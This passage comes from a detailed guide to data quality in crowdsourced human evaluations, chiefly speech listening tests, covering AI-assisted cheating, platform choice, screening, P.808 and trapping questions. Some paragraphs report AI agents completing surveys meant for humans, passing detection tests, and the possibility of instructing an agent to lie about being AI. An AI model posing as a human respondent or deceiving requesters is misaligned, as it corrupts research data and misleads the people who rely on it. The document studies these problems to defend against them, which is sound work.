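| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These failure rates are not rates of agent use, because a person who pastes in an answer can fail the typing test, and one who copies a whole question into a chatbot may copy the hidden instruction too. On Prolific, 12 of 200 people failed, which is not significantly more than the 5 of 211 who failed in person, so the result is compatible with the estimate of 1% or less by Gordon and colleagues.

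An expert who knew the tests in advance could still build an agent that always passed the four tests it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. This kind of cheating is therefore unprofitable for now, but that would change if running an agent cost less than the survey paid.

Using sound may not be enough to keep AI agents out of a listening test. Some of the twelve detection tests required respondents to process sound or images, but none of these was among the five that worked. The other seven either caught fewer than 5% of the agents or wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people.

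Researchers have also blamed bots for odd answers before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts that in 2022 two psychologists attributed over 97% of their questionnaire responses to bots, but later papers argued that most such responses come from people. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots because of unusual response times. Chetverikov (2026) disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that the times were not enough to show bots were present, but maintained that online behavioral studies are vulnerable.

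### Asking workers not to use AI and blocking pasting

The simplest countermeasure is to ask workers not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on 720 Prolific workers, combining requests with obstacles to AI use. They made the request either indirectly, by asking for a summary in the worker's own words, or directly, by telling workers not to use a language model. The obstacles were showing the text as an image and blocking copying and pasting.

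| Estimated AI use | No obstacle | Text as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use AI with either obstacle cut the classifier's estimate of AI use by over 40%, but about one worker in six still seems to have used it. The request alone lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 24.0%, while the share of workers who admitted using ChatGPT fell much further, from 15.8% to 3.0%. Some workers probably kept using it but stopped admitting it, so when a requester bans AI, workers' own reports may greatly understate how many still use it.

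Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers to promise not to use AI and did not ask another 50. They detected AI use by none of the workers they asked and four of those they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, making the request takes almost no effort, and it makes clear that using AI breaks the task's conditions.

Asking for answers without AI deters some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to take their survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed some of the ordinary surveys but refused all 30 that asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. Agents that finished a survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI if asked. But someone determined to cheat could choose an agent that neither refuses nor discloses that it is AI, or instruct one to lie.

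Preventing workers from pasting text can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried this with 51 Mechanical Turk workers, they still suspected at least 27.5% of using AI. Another 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Apparently some people who can't paste an AI answer will type nonsense instead. Seven workers seem to have disabled the page's monitoring software. Blocking pasting also means requesters can't use it to identify chatbot users, and it doesn't stop a worker from showing a chatbot a screenshot and clicking the rating it suggests.

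### Keystroke records and platform detectors

Keystroke records are strong evidence when the answer is long. If a 90-word explanation appears after three keystrokes, the worker didn't type it there. Copying or pasting alone is much weaker evidence. In Xu and Malkin's surveys that allowed pasting, nearly 31% of people copied or pasted at least once, and some might have been looking up a word. Their stricter rules ignored text of fewer than ten words, but could still fail a worker who pasted in an answer they had written in a word processor and pass one who retyped a chatbot's answer.

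Completion time is a poor guide to whether a worker used AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support looking for AI users among the fastest workers.

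These records are least useful for ratings, the answers that evaluations most often collect. A rating leaves no text to inspect, and the worker may be using a chatbot on a phone that the survey page can't monitor. Requesters can also ask for a written explanation, which gives them something to check but gives workers another reason to use AI. Spoken answers or supervised video calls are harder to fake, but Rilla and colleagues note that they raise privacy concerns, and supervision takes a lot of staff time.

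Prolific offers two detectors. The first, released in May 2025 according to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*, checks free-form answers for chatbot-written text. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 42.5% of assisted submissions had no AI-assisted free-form answer for it to find. The second checks for agents and works with any type of question. It combines over 20 signals, such as mouse movements and pacing, but isn't designed to detect a person who asks a chatbot and then clicks the answer. Assistive technology can also trigger it by mistake.

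Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* claims that the agent detector was 100% accurate in testing and offers requesters twice their money back, in credits, for any agent "our powerful study checks miss". But the terms cover only submissions that the detector has flagged, so a requester receives nothing for an agent that gets past it, even with other evidence of AI use. The guarantee also excludes chatbot-assisted answers from people. It applies only to studies built with four particular tools, so a laboratory that runs a listening test on its own website would not qualify.

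Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. A platform can do this, unlike a requester who sees only one suspicious answer. Removing the heaviest users would help a lot if the platform could identify them without also removing honest workers whose typing looks unusual.

### When a model's judgement counts as a person's

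In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 58 of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience had used it to evaluate models' outputs, more than for any other purpose. AI assistance can be especially damaging in these evaluations because a chatbot's errors may not cancel out as errors from random clicking do. For example, a chatbot may consistently favour longer answers or ones written in a style like its own.

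Suppose people prefer system A to system B by 55% to 45%, but a popular chatbot chooses B 80% of the time. If 1% of the answers come from the chatbot, A's share falls only to 54.65%. If one answer in seven comes from the chatbot, the result is a tie. A large test would reach that share only if AI use were far more common than Sehgal and colleagues observed, but a small test in which seven workers each judge the same number of pairs would reach it if one worker always asked the chatbot.

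The damage is harder to notice when the test is meant to show whether a model can replace human judges. Suppose the model agrees with people on 65% of pairs. If a fifth of the supposedly human answers come from a similar model that agrees with the first 95% of the time, the measured agreement rises to 71%. The model then appears to predict people's preferences better than it does, and the requester may rely on it more. Kim's method of supplementing a few human ratings with thousands from a model has the same weakness, because it depends on the human ratings being a separate source of information.

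AI-assisted answers can also look like good work. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues identified as AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but were more alike. The people Asher and colleagues suspected of outsourcing their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A requester who keeps the workers with the best or most consistent answers could therefore favour those who used AI. Aicher and colleagues kept data from the three people who agreed most in each group of seven. If three people in a group had asked the same chatbot, they might well have been the three kept.

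## Choosing a platform and screening workers

Before a test begins, the requester decides where to recruit workers and which of them to admit. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, found that these choices can change the result even when the recordings stay the same. They used human recordings of 50 sentences and versions of the same sentences generated by three text-to-speech systems, FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS. Different groups rated how natural the same 200 clips sounded, from 1 to 5. In each group, nine people rated each clip, so each average below comes from 450 ratings.

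| Who rated the clips | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no filter | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Mechanical Turk, at least 95% approval and 1,000 approved tasks | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Same filter, United States only | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Same filter, United Kingdom only | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Same filter, India only | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
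| Same filter, passed a trial task | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| University students | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

Chiang and colleagues don't assume that any of these rankings is the true one, so the scores alone can't show which ranking is right. But when groups recruited in different ways agree, that is some evidence for their ranking. The last five groups all ranked VITS first, Tacotron2 second and FastSpeech2 last, although the two weaker systems scored almost the same in India. Only the first two groups, which had neither a country filter nor a trial task, ranked FastSpeech2 above Tacotron2.

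### Choosing a platform

Most of the evidence about screening comes from Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists. The closure also removed its workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). But other platforms offer similar filters, so the results are still useful.

Americans on Mechanical Turk scored the human recordings only 0.14 above the lowest-rated system, while Americans on Prolific scored them 1.31 above it, so nationality can't explain the difference. Chiang and colleagues note that Prolific checks workers' phone numbers and government ID, which may keep out some bad accounts, but they didn't test this.

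The Prolific group had only nine people, compared with 90 on Mechanical Turk, and each of the nine rated all 200 clips. One or two unusual listeners can sway the averages of such a small group, so the margin of error may be nearer 0.4 points than the 0.1 or so that the paper's confidence intervals imply. Because the same nine people rated every system, chance is still unlikely to explain the 1.31-point gap, but it could easily explain the 0.10-point gap between VITS and Tacotron2.

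A second experiment supports that interpretation. Chiang and colleagues gave four new groups of nine American Prolific workers different instructions. The group with the original instructions now rated Tacotron2 (3.23) above VITS (3.14). VITS came first, with 3.98, when workers had to judge only distortion, and last, with 2.95, when they had to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise. The wording probably caused some of that change, but with nine people in each group it's hard to say how much.

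Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, used larger groups and a simpler task to compare platforms. Kay asked people how far they agreed with each statement in 27 contradictory pairs, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and on Connect, a platform run by CloudResearch, people who agreed with one statement mostly disagreed with its opposite. On Mechanical Turk, for over 96% of the pairs, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other. Among individual workers, 48% on Mechanical Turk tended to give similar answers to opposite statements, compared with 1% on Connect and none on Prolific.

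*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* reports that, without filters, only Prolific provided good data on every measure. With filters, CloudResearch did too, but Mechanical Turk still did badly. One of the paper's authors worked at Prolific.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object to blaming the platform. They argue that good online data takes a lot of design work and expertise, and that a proper online study may cost as much as one in person. Kay gave everyone the same survey, so its design can't fully explain why the platforms differed, though a better design might have narrowed the gap.

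A platform's reputation can also go out of date. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* reports that early studies found Mechanical Turk workers' answers to personality questionnaires almost exactly as consistent as answers collected in person, even when the workers earned one cent. A small pilot of the actual task is a better guide than a comparison from several years ago.

Practical limits may determine which platform to use. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach*, ran listening tests on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Microworkers in 2018. Clickworker and Microworkers couldn't play audio inside a task, so the researchers had to build their own websites, which took about eight weeks each. Collecting the ratings took one day on Microworkers, three on Mechanical Turk and eleven on Clickworker. Microworkers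 charged a fee of about 9.5% of the workers' pay, while the other two charged 40%. The researchers used Clickworker for German speech because they had failed to reach German speakers through Mechanical Turk.

### Approval records

Screening workers by their approval records made almost no difference in the tests by Chiang and colleagues. The largest change was in the score for human recordings, which fell from 3.86 to 3.74, level with VITS, so workers with good records were, if anything, worse at telling human speech from synthetic speech.

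Kay had a similar result with 600 workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had approval rates above 95%. Of these, 43% tended to give similar answers to opposite statements, compared with 48% of the unfiltered workers.

Requiring an approval rate of at least 95% may do little to screen out careless workers, likely because nearly all workers already meet it. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) cites an earlier study that found this among workers recruited without restrictions. Suppose 40% of applicants are careless, and the filter admits 95% of them and 97% of the careful ones. About 39.5% of the admitted workers will be careless.

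Shimoni and Axelrod also tested Amazon's "Masters", workers whom Amazon selected and monitored using its own analysis of their performance. Participants had to answer sums such as 17 − 12 and rate out of 7 how far they agreed that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. The strictest rule was harsh, since it allowed no mistakes and accepted only a 1 on the cancer question. In a pilot, it excluded 80% to 85% of ordinary workers, whether or not they needed a 95% approval rate to take part, but almost none of the Masters.

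The Masters were older, however, with an average age of 45 in the main experiment, compared with 33 or 34 in the other groups. Shimoni and Axelrod recommend them mainly for studies that need neither many participants nor people who are new to research. A requester who wants to know what young people think of a voice would get more attentive workers by choosing Masters, but not the right audience.

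CloudResearch took a similar approach on a larger scale. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked for the company, report in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. Assessing workers directly avoids relying on requesters who approve everything, but a requester then has to trust the company's judgement of who is careful.

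A modest approval threshold costs nothing, does little harm, and may exclude a few of the worst accounts. Requiring thousands of completed tasks is more questionable because it shuts out newcomers without ensuring that the experienced workers are careful. The comparison of platforms and panels found that approval ratings didn't predict data quality, but workers' reasons for using a site did. The worst data came from Mechanical Turk workers who called the site their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it.

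### Country and language

A country filter should match the people who will use the system, because it can change the result a lot. British and American workers on Mechanical Turk gave the human recordings similar scores, 3.71 and 3.87, but the British scored FastSpeech2 more than a point lower than the Americans did, so they were not just harsher in general. Chiang and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more tolerant of unnatural speech, or that listeners in the two countries may differ in their English or their headphones.

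Carelessness is at least as plausible an explanation for the American group's leniency as nationality. Americans on Prolific were about as critical of FastSpeech2 as the British were, which suggests that the leniency was specific to Mechanical Turk's American workers. Maniati and colleagues also found more suspicious pages among American workers than among British ones. A requester who compares countries on one platform may be comparing how carefully people in each country use it.

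A worker's location is a poor indicator of which languages they speak. Mechanical Turk assumed that its workers were fluent in English and offered no filter for fluency. Self-reports are better but can be very unreliable for rare groups. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research*, the neuroscientist Isabel Gauthier says that when she tried to recruit twins online, most of the pairs weren't twins.

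To test voice-disguising software, Ménestrel and colleagues combined several of Prolific's filters, admitting only people who said they were native English speakers, had no hearing difficulties, and had been born in and still lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. Someone who lied about one of these would have needed consistent answers on the others to pass. The filters also excluded honest people, such as native speakers who had emigrated from Australia. The researchers acknowledge that they still relied on self-reported fluency.

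A short language test is harder to fake. On Clickworker, Naderi and colleagues played workers three passages in German and asked them to choose the correct statement about each from three options. Someone guessing would get all three right only one time in 27. But the test measures comprehension, and a fluent second-language speaker may still hear an accent differently from a native speaker. This difference doesn't always change the results. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, the students, who spoke Chinese as their first language, ranked the systems in the same order as the Prolific workers.

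### Hearing, headphones and background noise

Under P.808, the International Telecommunication Union's standard for crowdsourced speech tests, workers qualify before they rate anything. The requester uses the platform's filters to find people with good records, then asks about their language, hearing and equipment. A random selection of those who qualify train by listening to clips that cover the full range of quality. At the start of each rating task, the requester checks the worker's surroundings and headphones. Ideally, workers repeat the training after 60 minutes.

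For the hearing test on Mechanical Turk, Naderi and colleagues played workers five recordings, each of three spoken digits in noise 11.2 decibels stronger than the speech. Workers could replay each recording as often as they liked before typing the digits. Of 327 workers, 133 (41%) failed. That many are unlikely to have damaged hearing, so some probably failed because of poor headphones, noisy rooms or little patience. Excluding them all suits a requester who only wants good ratings, but requesters shouldn't tell workers who failed that they have a hearing problem.

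On Clickworker, the researchers instead played faint noises and asked workers whether they heard anything. They ended up excluding nobody based on the answers, because a worker could falsely claim to have heard a noise, and an honest "no" might only mean that the volume was low.

A badly worded test can also exclude careful people. Naderi and colleagues checked that Microworkers participants could hear both stereo channels by playing numbers that alternated between the left and right ears and asking for their sum. Initially, 141 of 197 workers failed either this test or an attention check. Many had typed the numbers one by one instead of adding them, which also showed that they had heard both channels. After the researchers accepted either answer, 48 failed.

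*Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (Naderi and Möller, 2020) describes a way to check a worker's surroundings without using the microphone. The worker hears two copies of a sentence, one with slightly more hiss, and says which is better or that they can't hear a difference. In a laboratory, 19 people with normal hearing could detect a difference of about 9.9 decibels in a quiet room, but needed about 11.3 with simulated street noise. They needed 12.4 with loudspeakers and 9.3 with their own headphones. Professional headphones did no better than their own, which is reassuring for tests that people take at home.

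Workers judged four such pairs online. Naderi and Möller tried three sizes of difference and several pass marks, and compared the resulting scores with laboratory scores for the same clips. In the strictest version, where workers had to get three of four 6-decibel differences right, scores from workers who passed correlated at 0.98 with the laboratory scores, compared with 0.92 for those who failed. Several of the other versions showed no clear benefit, so the strictest version's success may be partly luck.

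People who failed the test rated noisy clips too high, probably because the noise around them masked the noise in the clip, and rated quiet clips too low. Because these errors are systematic, more ratings from people in noisy rooms would not correct them. But the test is easy to pass by luck. A worker who never chooses "no detectable difference" and guesses between the two clips will get at least three out of four right 31% of the time.

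*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) describes software that builds these tests into a worker's first rating task. Workers who fail are still paid for that task but can't do any more. Building the tests in was four to five times as fast as running a separate qualification stage, where the requester waits for the selected workers to return. Workers who pass the test of surroundings get a certificate that expires after 30 minutes, which cut total working time by 40% compared with repeating the test every time. In *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge*, Reddy, Gopal and colleagues (2020) used a similar system to judge 28 entries in a competition to remove noise from speech, and tested raters' surroundings every hour.

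The software can also check the list of connected audio devices for a headset, but it found one in only 40% of sessions because it misses many headphones without microphones. Results from those sessions were no more consistent than results from the rest. Excluding workers because no headset was detected would therefore discard many good ratings.

### How well P.808 screening works

Crowd scores collected under P.808 agree well with laboratory scores. Scores collected with the open-source software had a correlation of 0.954 with those from a laboratory test of 50 kinds of damaged telephone speech. The three tests by Naderi and colleagues also agreed well, although their screening varied a lot.

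| | Mechanical Turk | Clickworker | Microworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language check | Location in the United States | Test of spoken German | Worker's own word |
| Hearing check | Digits in noise | Faint noises, excluded nobody | Worker's own word |
| Check of surroundings | Pairs of clips | Microphone recording | Worker's own word |
| Ratings per type of damage | 217 | 102 | 97 |
| Correlation with laboratory scores | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
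| Types of damage scored more than 0.5 points off | 1 of 48 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 72 |

The Mechanical Turk test had the strictest screening and the fewest large errors, and Naderi and colleagues think the screening helped. But that test also collected more than twice as many ratings for each type of damage, and the three tests used different recordings. Of the other two tests, the one that relied on workers' self-reports had the higher correlation. The figures therefore don't prove that stricter screening improved the results.

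The last row shows the errors that remained after the researchers adjusted the crowd's scores to the laboratory's scale. Before this adjustment, the Mechanical Turk workers scored too generously, and a 4.0 from them corresponded to about 3.5 in the laboratory. Screening had produced a nearly correct ranking but not correct scores, which matters to a requester who has promised a MOS of 4.0.

The open-source software's developers also compared submissions that passed the checks with those that failed, across five runs of the same test on different days. For the test of surroundings, the average correlation between runs was 0.994 among submissions that passed and 0.855 among those that failed. This difference exaggerates the benefit, because far fewer submissions failed and averages based on fewer ratings vary more. The developers warn that the comparison doesn't show the exact effect of each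 filter.

All these validations used speech with faults such as noise, poor connections or low volume. They show that screened workers can hear these faults, but not that the workers can judge whether a synthetic voice puts the emphasis in the right place.

Ménestrel and colleagues adapted the approach to Prolific in September 2026, using one study for screening and another for rating. The screening included a headphone check based on the Huggins pitch, a faint tone that listeners can hear only when each ear receives a slightly different noise. Loudspeakers mix the two noises in the air, so the tone disappears. Workers had to pass again every hour, and the researchers assumed that they stayed in a quiet place and kept their headphones on between screenings.

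Each worker who passed could do up to eight rating tasks of about 90 seconds, so the researchers offered eight times as many places for rating as for screening. Of the 127 who passed, 25 never rated a clip, which is a drawback of splitting the study in two. The whole test still cost only €371 for 16,168 ratings, or about 2.3 cents each. Splitting the study also keeps people who fail the screening out of the rating stage, so the requester doesn't have to remove their ratings later.

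### Trial tasks

A trial task has workers do a short version of the real work before the requester admits them. It checks for workers who have a quiet room and good headphones but don't bother to listen. Chiang and colleagues gave 90 workers with good approval records ten pairs of clips, each containing a human recording and a synthetic version, and asked them to choose the more natural clip in each pair. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice, and only 29 chose it more than seven times out of ten.

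A worker who guesses has a 5.5% chance of passing the trial, so it is a much stronger filter than an approval rate. If 40% of applicants guess and 70% of the careful ones pass, fewer than 5% of those admitted will be guessers. At $0.90 per trial, finding each of the 29 workers cost $2.79, about as much as paying someone to rate 60 clips in the main test.

These 29 workers rated FastSpeech2 0.34 below Tacotron2, whereas earlier workers with the same approval record had rated it 0.09 above. The differences between all three systems were now statistically significant. Random clicking in the earlier tests would explain why the systems' scores were so close together. It wouldn't explain FastSpeech2's lead, but that lead was small enough to be chance.

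The trial may also have selected people with particular tastes. It used the same three systems as the main test, and four of its ten pairs included FastSpeech2, compared with three for each of the others. An attentive worker who preferred FastSpeech2 to the human voice would have had those four answers marked wrong and failed. The workers who passed were therefore more likely to dislike FastSpeech2 and might be expected to give it low scores. Their high score for the human recordings is even weaker evidence of careful listening, because they had to prefer those recordings to pass the trial.

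Chiang and colleagues warn of selection bias. The British, Prolific and student groups did not take the trial, yet they also preferred Tacotron2, so the new ranking is probably right. But they preferred it by less, between 0.10 and 0.23 points, so the trial may have inflated the difference.

This bias gets worse as synthetic speech improves. Suppose a careful listener prefers the human recording in a certain share of pairs and must choose it in at least eight out of ten to pass.

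| Share of pairs in which a careful listener prefers the human | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 40% | 1% |

When people can't tell human and synthetic speech apart, careful listeners do no better on the screening test than workers who never play the clips, and they do worse if the synthetic voice is slightly more pleasant. The few who pass will be lucky guessers or people with an unusual dislike of synthetic speech, who are poorly suited to judging it.

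Some systems are already close to this point. Ménestrel and colleagues asked listeners which of two similar words, such as "back" and "bag", they had heard. Listeners chose the right word about 95% of the time for Qwen3-TTS, a recent text-to-speech system, and about 96% of the time for human recordings (90.2% and 91.8% after correcting for guessing). This test measures how clear the speech is, not how natural it sounds. The Hindi listeners in the 2024 study by Varadhan and colleagues did judge naturalness, and they rated two synthetic voices almost equal to a human when they compared unlabelled pairs.

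A fairer trial uses pairs whose right answer depends on something the requester did to the clip. The requester can add hiss to one copy, as Naderi and Möller did, or ask which of two similar words the voice said. To find people who notice subtler faults, the requester can move the stress to the wrong syllable in a good synthetic clip. The linguists in the study by Bamgbose and colleagues agreed well about wrong stress but poorly about expressiveness, so a flat delivery would be a bad test item. The clips should also come from a system that isn't in the main test, so that workers' opinions of a competing system don't affect whether they qualify.

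The requester can check whether the trial has changed the result by letting a random sample of the people who failed it rate the main clips too. If they are careless, their scores should rank the systems in the same order but with smaller differences. If they consistently prefer a different system, the trial may have excluded people who listened carefully and disagreed.

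## Building checks into the task

A worker who passes every screening test can still stop listening halfway through the real task. Requesters can discourage this by designing the task so that not listening saves no time, and they can include items that reveal who has stopped paying attention.

### Playback, timers, payment codes and task limits

The simplest control is to disable the rating button until the clip has finished. The 20-cent task takes 60 seconds to do honestly but only 10 seconds to click through. With a 5% chance of detection, a worker caught cheating had to lose $3.13 to cancel the gain from cheating. If the clips last 40 seconds and must play to the end, cheating takes about 50 seconds, and a loss of 47 cents is enough.

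Forced playback doesn't ensure that workers listen, though. They can turn the sound off or play clips in several windows at once. Maniati and colleagues required workers to play every clip, and some still failed the trapping question.

Minimum times are a poor way to make people read. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, and 41.5% said they spend the extra time on other things. In the language study *Hey, guess what* (2026), nine people failed the attention checks. Prolific flagged only one of them for finishing too quickly, and the other eight were automatically approved.

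Questions about the content are harder to pass just by waiting, though someone who skims for the answers can still pass. Most people who tried Aicher and colleagues' argument system skipped at least part of the introduction. A short quiz on what the system could do, with another look at the introduction for anyone who got it wrong, might have helped them. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) paid participants £0.25 for each correct answer about the search results and podcasts they had just seen or heard.

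Payment codes need protection too. Eickhoff and de Vries (2012), in *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, report that workers made up codes, reused old ones, or submitted empty tasks and said that no code had appeared. A single-use code tied to one account stops people from inventing or sharing codes, but it shows only that somebody reached the last page. Researchers also lose some good data when they rely on codes. *To Each Their Own* (2025) fell seven short of its target of 700 workers because a few people entered wrong codes or identifiers and the researchers couldn't match their answers.

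A limit on tasks per worker reduces the damage one person can do. Reddy and colleagues restricted the number of clips per rater to prevent fatigue, but a limit also caps how many answers a fast cheat can submit. In the earlier example, the tenth of workers who skipped the audio supplied 40% of the answers. If everyone did the same number of tasks, those workers would supply only 10%. However, cheats are harder to spot when there are fewer answers from each person.

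### Do trapping questions improve speech ratings?

*Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments* (Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues, 2015) compared three kinds of trapping question with none. On Crowdee, a German mobile platform, 179 workers rated 200 speech clips with 50 kinds of damage, such as background noise or gaps. Laboratory listeners had already rated every clip. The workers judged five clips at a time and had to hear each one to the end.

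Three of the four groups also got a sixth clip containing a trap. In the first version, a new voice broke in after four seconds, said that the Crowdee team wanted people to work conscientiously and attentively, and asked for a particular rating. In the second, animal noises interrupted the speech and the worker had to identify the animals immediately. In the third, workers heard the same noises but weren't asked about them until after all the clips, so an inattentive worker would have to go back through everything.

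| Trap | Correlation with laboratory scores | Typical error, in points | Kinds of damage on which crowd and laboratory agreed | Submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.426 | 27 of 50 | none |
| Spoken message | 0.909 | 0.375 | 35 of 50 | 2 |
| Animals, asked at once | 0.897 | 0.411 | 30 of 50 | 1 |
| Animals, asked at the end | 0.909 | 0.390 | 30 of 50 | 46 |

The two averages "agreed" if their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. On this measure, only the group that heard the message did significantly better than the group without traps (p = 0.023).

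If the message worked, it did so by making people more careful, not by catching cheats, since it led to only two rejections. Naderi and colleagues think workers took more care because the message told them that their answers mattered, but it also told them that someone was checking. A plain instruction to choose a certain rating would have helped to separate these two explanations, but none of the groups got one.

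The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated the control group's 27 as exact when it could easily have been a few higher or lower by chance. An ordinary comparison of 27 out of 50 with 35 out of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.10. A paired test might be more sensitive, since both groups heard the same damage, but it would need the results for each kind of damage.

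Deutsche Telekom's *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017), which presented the same experiment to the International Telecommunication Union, adds that the workers without traps didn't finish all their tasks. Their averages therefore came from fewer ratings, which would make their typical error larger even if they had listened just as well.

However, many of the workers were students who had taken part in laboratory tests, and Naderi and colleagues suspect that people on the new platform had little motivation to cheat yet. Traps might help more where cheating is common. A spoken message takes a few seconds, so it is worth using even on this limited evidence.

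Deutsche Telekom recommended both trapping clips and motivational messages. Reddy and colleagues give an example from a later test that kept the interruption but left out the explanation, only telling the listener to select option 2. If the explanation, rather than the interruption, made people more careful, the shorter version loses that benefit.

### What trapping questions miss

Few workers fail traps that they have learned to expect. In the five test runs reported in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, the filters removed about 11% of submissions, but only eight were removed for failing a trap. The workers had encountered a sample trap during training, which probably kept that number low. Hauser and Schwarz (2016), in *Attentive Turkers*, found that Mechanical Turk workers did better on attention checks than students did, and had predicted this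 because the workers are "a population that learns".

A low failure rate may therefore mean that people are listening carefully, or only that they are listening for the interruption. A strange voice breaking into a sentence is much easier to notice than a slightly unnatural pause.

Some researchers leave attention checks out on purpose. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of whether people can spot fraudulent links in emails, used none because people who fear a trick may become more attentive than usual. Naderi and colleagues hoped to produce this extra attention, which is useful when the goal is to match laboratory ratings. It is unwelcome when the goal is to learn whether ordinary customers would notice a fault while half listening.

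### Gold questions and hidden pairs

A gold question is harder to recognise than a trap because it looks like the rest of the task. In a listening test it might be a perfectly clean clip, a very poor one or, as in Buchholz and Latorre's trial, a pair that includes a human voice.

In the five runs of the P.808 test, average scores from submissions that passed the gold question correlated at 0.995 between runs, compared with 0.824 for those that failed. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, as it did for the test of surroundings. The P.808 software rejects work that fails a trap, but if a worker gets only the gold question wrong, it accepts the work and excludes the ratings. This distinction is sensible because a bad earphone can make an honest person misjudge a clean clip.

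Workers can sometimes pass gold questions by learning which answer is usually right. In an example from Eickhoff and de Vries, workers judge whether web pages are relevant to a search. If only 5% of the pages are relevant, a worker who rejects them all without looking is right 95% of the time. The gold questions therefore need a balanced mix of correct answers, even if the real items don't have one.

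Requesters can check ratings with hidden pairs. In comparison tests, the P.808 software plays the same undamaged clip twice, and the correct answer is "no difference". This catches people who always prefer the second clip but not people who always answer "no difference", so the requester also needs a pair with an obvious difference.

*SpeechOp* used both kinds of check in its text-to-speech and speech-editing studies, where workers compared a sample with a reference recording and rated its quality, naturalness, and similarity of voice and style. Workers failed if they rated a mismatched pair, which had two different speakers, above 3 for voice similarity, or if they rated an identical pair below 4 on any scale.

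No one can pass both checks by giving the same answer throughout. A worker who gives everything a 4 or 5 fails the mismatched pair, and one who gives everything a 3 or less fails the identical pair. A worker who clicks at random passes a mismatched pair 60% of the time, but gives an identical pair four scores of 4 or 5 only 2.6% of the time.

The rule for identical pairs is too strict in applying its cut-off to quality and naturalness as well as similarity. Two copies of a clip always have the same voice and style, but the clip itself may not be good. Real recordings in the text-to-speech study averaged 4.24 for quality and 4.16 for naturalness, so careful listeners probably gave some of them a 3. Applying the cut-off only to the similarity scores would avoid rejecting those listeners. Someone who clicks at random would then have a 16% chance of passing one identical pair and a 2.6% chance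 of passing two.

### How many checks to use

A worker who guesses at random has a 0.8% chance of passing three traps with five options each, and a 3.1% chance of passing five gold questions with two options each. Both rules exclude most guessers, but they also exclude some honest workers. If occasional slips or street noise make an honest worker miss 5% of checks, and the errors are independent, the three traps would exclude that worker 14% of the time and the five gold questions 23% of the time.

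| Checks | Mistakes allowed | Guessers who pass | Honest workers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 traps, five options | 0 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 gold questions, two options | 0 | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| 5 gold questions, two options | 1 | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| 10 gold questions, two options | 2 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 5 traps, five options | 1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

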